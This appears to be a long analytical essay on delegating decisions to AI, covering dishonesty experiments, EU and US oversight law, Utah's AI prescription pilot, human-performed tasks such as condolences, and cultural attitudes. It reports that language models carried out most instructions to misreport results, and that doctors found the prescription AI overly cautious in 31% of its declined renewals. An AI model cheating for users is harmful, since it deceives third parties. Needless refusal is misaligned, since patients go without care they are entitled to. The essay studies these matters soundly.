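| Reported the rolls herself | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Trained the machine by choosing a set of example reports | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

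Köbis and colleagues argue that the vaguer methods let people obtain a dishonest result without spelling it out, which makes it easier to keep thinking of themselves as honest. Some people who set the dial in the middle may just have been unsure what the machine would do. Both explanations create a problem for accountability, because a manager who tells an AI to "maximize profit" can later say that she never asked it to cheat.

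When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for dishonesty about a quarter of the time, and no more often from machines than from people. In a version about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people 85.0%.

The agents' responses differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty reduced it less.

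An employee who receives an improper order may refuse it, which prevents the harm that someone would otherwise have to answer for. This is a better reason for involving people than the one in the original argument. But it is a performance objection, because it would be weaker if AI systems became as likely to refuse as people are.

### The appeal of handing over responsibility

Some tasks are unpleasant largely because the person who does them is held responsible. A manager may find the paperwork for a dismissal easy but dread being the one who decided on it. If she lets an AI choose whom to dismiss, she avoids the part she dislikes most and can tell herself the choice was objective. People may therefore be keen to delegate the decisions for which others most want a person to be accountable.

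The evidence that people delegate for this reason is weaker than the evidence about what they do after delegating. In a second study, Köbis and colleagues let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated with every method of giving instructions. Feier and colleagues found that 56.2% delegated to the algorithm and 46.1% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both language experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

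Some evidence points the other way. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past reports, people preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Feier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which shifting responsibility was a powerful motive for delegating to other people. A manager who has to dismiss fifty people has far more reason to want distance from the decision than someone who stands to gain a few cents, and these experiments can't show what the manager would do.

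### Europe's rules on automated decisions and oversight

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand "human intervention", give their view and contest the decision.

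Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, adding a person who clicks "confirm" doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The person's involvement has to be more than a "token gesture", and they must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. Under that reading, the applicant would have had little protection, because SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation of its score and the bank could not have given one. The ruling leaves open how much weight a bank employee must give other evidence before the bank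 no longer draws strongly on the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (accepting a result that their own check should have led them to reject), and "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

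Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each result beforehand. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

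### California's rule for refusing care

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI system used by a health insurer "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, and they must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

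The law is closer to the accountability argument's conclusion than the European rules are, because it requires a qualified person to decide each case. It also specifies what she must look at, which makes it harder to turn her into a moral crumple zone. However, it covers only refusals, delays and changes, so an insurer may let AI approve care by itself. This makes sense if the main danger is that patients go without treatment, but it does less to protect a patient whose insurer automatically approves useless care.

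### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can make some medical decisions without a doctor's prior approval. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, Doctronic's AI system can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement covers roughly 190 drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and birth control, but no controlled substances.

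A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It has to pass complicated cases or conflicting information to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can pharmacists, who can see that the renewal came from an AI.

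Human approval recedes in three phases:

- *Phase one*: a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
- *Phase two*: doctors review each renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone out.
- *Phase three*: doctors review a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals.

In the second phase, doctors review renewals instead of approving them, so a doctor who spots a bad renewal may be too late to stop the patient from taking the first pill. The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold.

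Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber when the AI decides independently. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients can still seek compensation from Doctronic, which, according to Drug Topics, has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable. The physician would therefore not lose her licence over a decision she did not make, but she could perhaps still be sued. Her name on the prescription suggests that a human made the decision, although the company answers for the AI.

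On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the trial's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That is a good answer for phase one, but the trial is meant to test whether the state can do without that review. The American College of Physicians acknowledged the review in phase one but objected to what would follow. It argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement between doctors and the AI does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone.

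Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Doctors thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

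The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor checked only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second check of the approved renewals might have found problems the first doctor missed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

In 1,000 requests at these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would approve. In phase one, those 22 would not reach the pharmacy without further checks. In phase three, a 5–10% sample, checked after the prescriptions had gone out, would include only one or two of them on average. Some of the 22 may be harmless, since a doctor who wants more information has not necessarily found an error. Even so, the last phase would rely heavily on the AI to recognise which cases need a doctor.

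About three months into the refill trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet, though outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making the trial conditional on access to patients' existing health records. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to fully automate refills soon. None of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the programme was a doctor, although the state has since set up a working group with the medical board.

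Utah has extended the approach from renewals to new prescriptions. An AI made by Nolla Health is allowed to write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that this is one of three trials announced in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In December, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) described plans for another trial, limited to patients whose condition is stable.

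California and Utah both let AI approve requests and send many of the refusals to a person, but a wrong approval carries different risks in each state. In California, the AI approves insurance payment for care that a doctor has already recommended. In Utah, it renews prescriptions, so a wrong approval can directly injure the patient. Utah accepts this risk because refusing or delaying a renewal is also dangerous, since a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets.

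### Human control over weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human to approve each target. A Pentagon directive, last reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. Senior officials must review many such weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them. YouGov's finding about AI that selects targets without human review suggests that the policy is far from what the public wants.

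The rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. A month later, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

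A person may doubt a false alarm and refuse to act on it, which is a better reason than accountability for requiring a human decision to launch nuclear weapons. Punishing someone after a mistaken launch would achieve almost nothing, and the courts might not survive to do it.

### One refusal of care under each rule

Suppose a doctor says that a woman recovering from a stroke needs two more weeks in a rehabilitation clinic. Her private insurer's AI compares her with similar patients, predicts that she can go home now, and recommends refusing to pay. The table shows how the rules in California and in an EU country would treat four ways of handling this recommendation.

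| What the insurer does | SB 1120 | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI sends the refusal | Unlawful | A solely automated decision, which needs an exception |
| A clerk with no medical licence confirms it | Unlawful | Probably still solely automated if the clerk can't change it |
| A doctor signs 200 refusals without opening the files | Unlawful, but hard to prove without good records | Probably still solely automated |
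| A doctor studies the request and the patient's history, considers the prediction, and refuses | Lawful | Not solely automated, unless the prediction effectively settles the matter |

In the first three rows, the European insurer could not rely solely on its contract with the patient, because the decision uses health data, for which Article 22 requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. If another company produced the prediction and the insurer drew strongly on it, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the prediction itself could count as the automated decision.

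The AI Act might not help a patient whose private insurer refuses her claim. Its high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and public bodies' decisions about healthcare, but a private insurer's refusal of a single claim doesn't fit neatly into either category. If a public body refused her instead, the act would from December 2027 require a competent person with the power to override the AI, but it would not require that person to approve the refusal before she received it.

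In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody can review a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a signature given that quickly is not a human decision in any useful sense.

Even the fourth row depends on what happens to doctors who disagree with the AI. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said that the tool did not make coverage decisions. If the stroke patient's insurer gave its doctors the same target, a licensed doctor could read the file for ten minutes and might still feel unable to approve the two weeks. Her refusal could look lawful on paper, and the letter would have her name on it if the patient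 fell at home a few days later.

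## Tasks valued because a person does them

A widow who receives a letter of condolence already knows almost everything in it. She values it because a friend thought about her loss and took the trouble to write. The friend may benefit too, since finding the words makes her work out what the dead man meant to her. Neither of them would get these benefits if an AI system wrote the letter, even if its letter were more beautiful.

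Tasks valued because a person does them have two kinds of value that a perfect result from AI cannot replace. Value to the doer is what a person gains by doing the task herself, such as enjoyment, learning or authorship. Value to the recipient is what someone gains because another person gave time, attention or effort, as in nursing, prayer or an apology. Objections to delegation based on either kind are principle objections. The doer can choose to give up only her own value. For example, a friend writing to a widow can decide that she doesn't mind missing the experience of writing, but she can't decide for the widow that a machine's letter will do.

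### Enjoyment and authorship

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI is likely to affect the tasks people like. They asked 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well on 33 statements, such as whether the task felt pointless or made them happy. They then had the language model GPT-4o imitate workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks. Using an index based on AI patents, they compared tasks likely to be exposed to AI, meaning that AI could plausibly do them or greatly speed them up, with tasks unlikely to be exposed. Ratings on seven statements differed clearly between the two groups, by at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

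| What the task involves | Exposed tasks compared with others |
|---|---|
| Novel ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
| Feeling happy and positive | +0.13 |
| Freedom in how to do it | +0.11 |
| Feeling socially supported | −0.11 |
| Building relationships | −0.15 |
| Responding to others' emotions | −0.21 |
| In-person contact | −0.23 |

These differences are small. The difference in happiness is the same as if one worker in eight had rated an exposed task one point higher. The largest gain, for creativity, disappeared when Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, but the other six differences remained. The researchers suggest that workers underestimated how novel their tasks were. But the workers know their own jobs, so GPT-4o's ratings may have been wrong instead.

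Exposure also doesn't show whether anyone has lost the enjoyable part of a job. A designer may use AI to resize images and spend the afternoon sketching, or she may spend it correcting layouts that AI sketched. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers and software vendors usually decide what to automate. Ranjit and colleagues propose having workers make a rough sketch before the AI offers anything and letting them mark steps they want to do themselves.

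Approving each piece of AI text may not be enough to preserve a writer's sense of authorship. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 participants wrote an email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter with it, in varying order. The AI offered at most one sentence at a time, only on request, and the writer had to accept it before it was added to the text. On a seven-point scale, participants' sense of ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email. Writing with AI took less mental effort, and the quality was broadly similar.

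Part of that drop may come from the kind of text, since people may feel closer to an email than to a business proposal however they write it. Comparing two versions of the AI avoids this problem. Half the writers received suggestions that imitated a sample of their own prose. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others, although they also used more of the AI's text, by about five percentage points. An AI that sounds like the writer can therefore restore the feeling of authorship even when the person writes less of the text.

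*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people felt little ownership of a message that AI had written for them but did not name the AI as its author. Writing a longer prompt can increase people's sense of ownership, perhaps because they do more of the thinking themselves.

People who use AI in creative work can lose more than a sense of ownership. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in the US and UK. Creators found their AI-assisted work less authentic than work they had made alone. They also reported less motivation and positive feeling, and more guilt, shame and disgust. Their sense that the AI-assisted work held less of their love helped explain why it felt less authentic, even after the analysis controlled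 for effort, uniqueness, quality and how expensive the work seemed. However, the same person rated both love and authenticity, so the two ratings may reflect much the same feeling.

Someone who hates writing cover letters loses little by delegating them. Learning is different, because a person may need it without wanting it. A student who approves a perfect AI essay misses most of the practice the assignment was meant to provide.

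### Messages that count as evidence of care

Many people think less of someone who hands a personal message to AI. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports five studies with 3,649 British participants. According to a University of Guelph article, people tolerated AI help with writing code or planning a day, but judged it harshly for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Digital Watch's *Study warns against using AI for Valentine's messages* reports that people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the writing was good and they admitted using AI, so the objection can't be only to bad prose or deception.

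An apology is partly evidence about its sender. It suggests that he noticed what he did, thought about how it felt to someone else, and was willing to say so. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this idea with short messages, including an apology for suggestions that had been poorly received at work. Participants who saw the added line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI" treated the messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If this explanation is right, AI help should also make a cruel message count less against its sender, since some of the cruelty may have come from the AI.

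Even a small share of AI text can spoil a message for its reader. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader learned that AI had contributed 30% of a letter of encouragement and replied, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice".

AI can write sympathetic messages well enough for people to delegate them. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three language models and people with a psychology background answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters gave the models' replies average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20 and the humans' replies 3.71. The models' replies tended to follow a template. A widow who received six similar letters might notice this, though someone who read only one reply might not.

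People often choose to receive empathy from a human rather than an AI. In the most realistic of the four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. They chose a human 58.4% of the time. Those who later read a reply of each kind rated the AI's about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for how heard it made them feel.

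They may have expected the AI to do worse, in which case their objection was to its performance. But in two of the other studies, participants made 20 choices and read a reply after each, so most could discover how good the AI was. They still chose humans about 57% of the time overall. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) also describes an earlier experiment in which people preferred waiting considerably longer for a human response to getting one from AI at once.

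The human responders in Wenger and colleagues' studies were strangers, so the results probably understate how much people would prefer a friend. Participants also judged AI replies only when they had chosen AI, and they may have chosen it when they wanted only a kind, general answer.

### Prayer, preaching and therapy

People can value a human act without caring who wrote the words, as they do with prayer. Believers have long recited prayers from books, and this is generally regarded as praying. A woman who asks her congregation to pray for her sick son wants people to turn their minds to him. She receives that if a member reads out an AI-drafted prayer and means it, but not if an app generates a thousand prayers that nobody says.

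Preaching also depends on who speaks. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, studied a Buddhist temple that had introduced a robot preacher and ran a randomised experiment at a Taoist one. Worshippers found robots less credible than human preachers and showed less religious commitment after hearing a robot preach. A human preacher can show he believes a demanding teaching by living according to it, but a robot makes no sacrifices for what it preaches. A minister who preaches from an AI draft is a harder case, because he can still vouch for the message, but his congregation may expect him to have worked through the text himself that week.

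A therapy patient wants her panic attacks to stop, and she may also want someone to know what she has been through. AI could stop the attacks without providing that relationship. The nearest evidence comes from a study of single replies, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), in which 556 people compared responses to personal experiences. They rated AI's responses as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and AI kept its advantage over human responders when participants knew who had written each response. However, these participants were onlookers reading short texts, and a patient six months into treatment may care much more about whether anyone remembers her.

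Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether AI can offer more than a result in these tasks. *Tool or Companion?* describes the view that AI's empathy cannot be genuine, however authentic it seems, because it comes from learned language patterns, with no emotion behind them. A patient who accepts this view can still use an AI therapist for her panic attacks, as she might use a workbook.

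### Three hard cases

**Breaking up with a partner.** Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, analysed 131 public accounts, videos and articles about AI in romantic messages. Users often described AI as a translator that helped them put a feeling they already had into words that wouldn't make things worse. Wang and Luppi call this work "articulation labor" and note that friends and greeting cards have long helped with it. The researchers searched for difficult and hidden uses, so the accounts don't show how common the practice is.

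A woman whose partner is leaving her wants to hear his real reasons from him, and perhaps to have a chance to answer. If he tells the AI why he is leaving and checks that the draft is true, she can still get most of that, and the message may be kinder than one he would write himself. But if he only types "write a nice breakup text" and approves a draft saying they have "grown in different directions", he presents that as his reason, though he may never have thought it. Wang and Luppi similarly distinguish an AI that fixes spelling from one that interprets the partner and proposes what to say. One test is whether he could explain the message if she phoned to ask what he meant. If he would have to consult the AI, he has only appeared to tell her why he is leaving.

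A groom who reads out a wedding speech drafted by AI still says in public that he loves his wife. Saying the words is enough for traditional vows, since the couple make their promise in words that someone else wrote. In a personal speech, the choice of what to say also matters. When he describes the night she drove four hours to collect him after his car broke down, she assumes that he remembered it and chose to mention it.

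A wife who receives a heartfelt message that her husband wrote with AI may assume he spent time thinking about her. She is right if he gave the AI six stories and then cut the jokes that didn't sound like him, but wrong if he supplied only two names and a date and approved the first draft, however carefully he proofread it. He may feel guilty about this himself. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* reports five experiments in which people felt guiltier when they imagined using AI to write heartfelt messages than when they imagined writing the messages themselves. Carson and colleagues cite research that attributes such guilt to the dishonesty of passing off AI's words as one's own. Telling his wife he used AI would deal with the dishonesty, but he still wouldn't have spent the evening thinking about her. That may be why Claessens and colleagues'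 participants disapproved even of people who were open about using AI.

In two of the studies by Wenger and colleagues, including the one about participants' own lives, about a quarter of participants chose AI in most rounds. A lonely person who prefers an AI listener may want comfort at three in the morning, or to talk without burdening anyone. She isn't being deceived, because she knows that nobody is listening. The benefit of human attention would have been hers, so she is entitled to do without it. Experiments with single replies can't show whether she will be lonelier in a year, which is a separate and important question.

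Human approval would add little for her. If the company paid staff to approve each reply before she saw it, they might catch a dangerous answer, which is a good reason to have them. But an employee who clears 200 replies an hour has 18 seconds for each, and a badge reading "reviewed by a person" would make her think she was getting far more attention than she was. She might also have chosen the AI because she didn't want a stranger to read what she wrote. A friend who reads her whole message, thinks about it and then asks AI to help with the reply gives her much more than that employee does, even if he uses more of the AI's words.

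### Whether the preference for a person will fade

Perhaps people dislike AI condolences only because the practice is new. Shoppers now use automated checkouts instead of cashiers, and many people do their taxes with software without missing the accountant. Printed cards supply verses for birthdays and funerals, and few recipients feel cheated.

Some experiments fit this prediction. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* found in 2024 that labelling messages as AI-assisted made no significant difference to how readers judged their tone, clarity or ability to convey intent. However, its participants were mostly science and engineering students, and a message can be clear without showing that anyone cares. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 641 people rated relationship advice with a human label, an AI label or no label. AI-written advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for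 quality with the human label and 3.91 with the AI label, but the overall effect of the labels was too uncertain to meet the study's strict threshold. Findings about advice are also weak evidence about apologies, because people want advice mainly because it might help, while an apology has to come from the person who did the harm.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* gives a philosophical argument for expecting change. If the value of empathy depends on the recipient's attitude to whoever offers it, that attitude can change, as attitudes to animals can. If the value doesn't depend on that attitude, a recipient's dislike of AI empathy doesn't show that it lacks value, just as a parent's empathy matters whether or not the child recognises it. But by the same reasoning, a recipient's liking for AI empathy doesn't show that it has value. A parent's empathy matters partly because the parent really cares,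 and a child's feeling cared for by a machine doesn't mean that the machine cares.

Historically, such preferences seem to have shrunk without disappearing. John Ruskin complained in 1853 that industrial manufacture took the humanity out of making things. Most people now buy factory-made goods, yet Carson and colleagues cite experiments in which people still found handmade products more attractive, especially when they were meant to express something about their owner. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, and chess between humans has since become more popular. Unease about people passing off another's words as their own also long predates AI. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), a woman falls in love with a man through letters that another man wrote for him, and audiences readily understand why this matters to her.

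Each of these experiments measured the preference at only one point in time, so they can't show whether it is fading. I suspect AI-written thank-you notes will become as ordinary as printed cards, while people will still want effort from those close to them. They may have to look for that effort outside writing, though. Once anyone can produce a moving letter in seconds, a friend who spent an evening on a condolence letter will have trouble proving it, and may do better to visit the bereaved person.

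## Differences between cultures and social groups

Most participants in the studies described so far were American, so their views on which tasks to give to AI and which to keep for people may partly reflect American attitudes. Studies that compare countries suggest that people in very different places worry about AI in the same jobs, but that the level of worry varies widely between countries. Groups within a country also differ, and their views can change within two years.

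### Fear of AI in six jobs and twenty countries

For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, with samples representative by age and gender. *American Psychologist* published the final version in January 2026, but they submitted the paper in March 2024, so the answers are more than two and a half years old.

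Participants considered doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. They answered three sets of questions, all on scales from 0 to 100:

1. How far should a good member of each occupation be warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative?
2. How far could AI, "at its full potential", have each of these eight traits?
3. How afraid are you of AI working in each occupation?

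Fear of AI judges ranked first or second in all 20 countries, and fear of AI journalists ranked last or second to last in 17. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests that AI journalists worry people less because readers can decide what to do with a news story, while defendants have little choice about a verdict.

The overall level of fear varied more. Averaged over the six jobs, it was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. To check whether chance could explain such differences, Dong and colleagues built 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole survey. For any one job, the standard deviation of the country averages was about 4 to 6 points for the real countries and 1 to 2 points for the artificial ones. The differences between countries are therefore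 larger than chance would produce, but modest on a 100-point scale.

### The mismatch model

Dong and colleagues attribute these fears to a mismatch between the traits people think a job needs and the traits they think AI could have. The more AI falls short, the more people fear its use in that job. The traits people consider necessary vary by job as well as by culture. They cite earlier research in which Americans thought a doctor must be both warm and competent, while a manager had to be competent but didn't need to be warm.

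To test the model, the researchers counted, for each person and job, on how many of the eight traits AI's potential equalled or exceeded the requirement. The table below shows this count for care workers in two imaginary countries, using invented scores. People in both countries rate AI's potential equally, but those in country A expect more of a care worker.

| Trait | AI's potential (both countries) | Required in country A | Required in country B |
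|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50 | 90 | 75 |
| Sincere | 55 | 90 | 70 |
| Tolerant | 65 | 90 | 60 |
| Fair | 70 | 85 | 65 |
| Competent | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| Determined | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| Intelligent | 85 | 75 | 65 |
| Imaginative | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| **Traits AI matches** | | **3 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

In the real data, each additional trait that AI matched was associated with about 1 point less fear, so the model would predict that a typical person in country B is about 3 points less afraid of AI care workers than one in country A. The count is crude because it counts AI's 40-point shortfall on warmth and its 5-point shortfall on competence in country A as one mismatch each.

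At 1 point per matching trait, the largest possible difference, between zero and eight matches, would be 8 points. That is less than the gap between the most and least fearful countries, which was more than 11 points. Among individuals, the number of matches explained less than 0.5% of the variation in fear.

The model did much better with averages. Across the 120 combinations of country and job, the average number of matches explained 40% of the variation in average fear, probably because averaging cancels out many personal differences. But people everywhere fear AI more in some jobs than in others, and the figure fell to 15% once the analysis allowed for this. People's ratings of AI's potential in each country were not, on their own, related to their fear. The model therefore helps to explain why people fear AI more in one job than in another, but does little to explain why Indians reported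 so much more fear than the Japanese.

In China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries, more matches were not associated with less fear. Dong and colleagues note that a few such exceptions would be expected by chance among 20 countries. The model also underestimated fear of AI judges in most places, so people must object to something the eight traits don't cover, perhaps that no one can be held responsible for a verdict.

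Fear of AI is also only indirect evidence of what people delegate to it. A patient may fear a hospital replacing its doctors with AI and still ask an AI about her own test results.

### How much control people want

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked more directly about control in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people, each of whom had imagined a future AI for a purpose such as running a home, teaching or protecting wildlife. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to have control over the AI and to feel connected to it. They also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

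| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI with autonomy to AI with little autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that interacts on its own terms to AI that interacts on people's terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Ge and colleagues relate the results to two ideas of the self. People in European American settings tend to see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while people in Chinese settings more often see themselves as connected to their surroundings, which also act on them. Someone with the second view may find it less strange for a machine to take the initiative.

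The groups differed much less about control than about connection or autonomy. Culture accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings of control, and Chinese participants still rated control well above the midpoint. Many of them wanted an AI that acts autonomously and also thought people should control what it does. This is compatible with the bounded autonomy that Wheeler and colleagues found among Americans.

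The samples were small, and the Chinese participants were younger and more often male. The results held when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Nobody used an AI system during the study, so the answers may not predict what people would do with one.

In some settings, nationality makes little difference. *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a survey of people with life-threatening heart disease in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, found broadly similar views in all three countries. Patients welcomed personalised risk predictions and wanted to share in treatment decisions, but few supported delegating those decisions to algorithms. All three countries are wealthy and close to one another, so patients elsewhere may feel differently.

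### Why one cultural trait does not explain a country

Dong and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between fear of AI in any of the six jobs and several national characteristics, including individualism, religiosity, wealth, the rule of law and how strictly people enforce social norms. Their results therefore don't support explanations based on a single trait, such as the claim that Asians accept AI because they are collectivist. With only 20 countries, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so they could have missed moderate ones.

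*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries with an index that scores democracy from 0 to 10. People in less democratic countries accepted AI more and thought it more trustworthy. After adjustment for wealth, education, age, gender and knowledge of AI, a country 5 points lower on the index scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on these measures. Adding an index of individualism and collectivism made little difference.

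Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions may expect less explanation from AI, or people raised to defer to authority may accept AI more readily. The survey can't test either idea. It also can't rule out other explanations, because the full analysis has 11 predictors for only 47 countries.

Differences that look cultural can come from institutions. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a study of attitudes to ChatGPT, cites research in which Japanese participants were less afraid than Swedish ones of losing their jobs to AI. One possible reason is that Japanese employers are less inclined to dismiss workers when they adopt AI. If so, a change in employment practices could alter Japanese attitudes even if people's views of machines stayed the same.

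How a country compares with others in its attitudes to AI also depends on the question asked. India had one of the highest levels of fear in the survey by Dong and colleagues, yet GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, reports that people in India and China are often more optimistic about AI than people in the US and Britain. Japan had one of the lowest levels of fear in Dong and colleagues' survey, but *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* found low trust in algorithms there.

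These results don't have to conflict, because someone who expects AI to become powerful has reason to be both afraid of it and enthusiastic about it. In 32 countries covered by Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), people under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and most likely to be excited about it (56%). People in some countries may also be more likely to choose extreme numbers on rating scales, which would affect comparisons of fear more than the order in which people rank jobs.

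Behaviour may be a better basis for comparison, and it also differs between countries. According to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, people take advantage of a cooperative AI more readily than of a cooperative human in some countries, but not in others.

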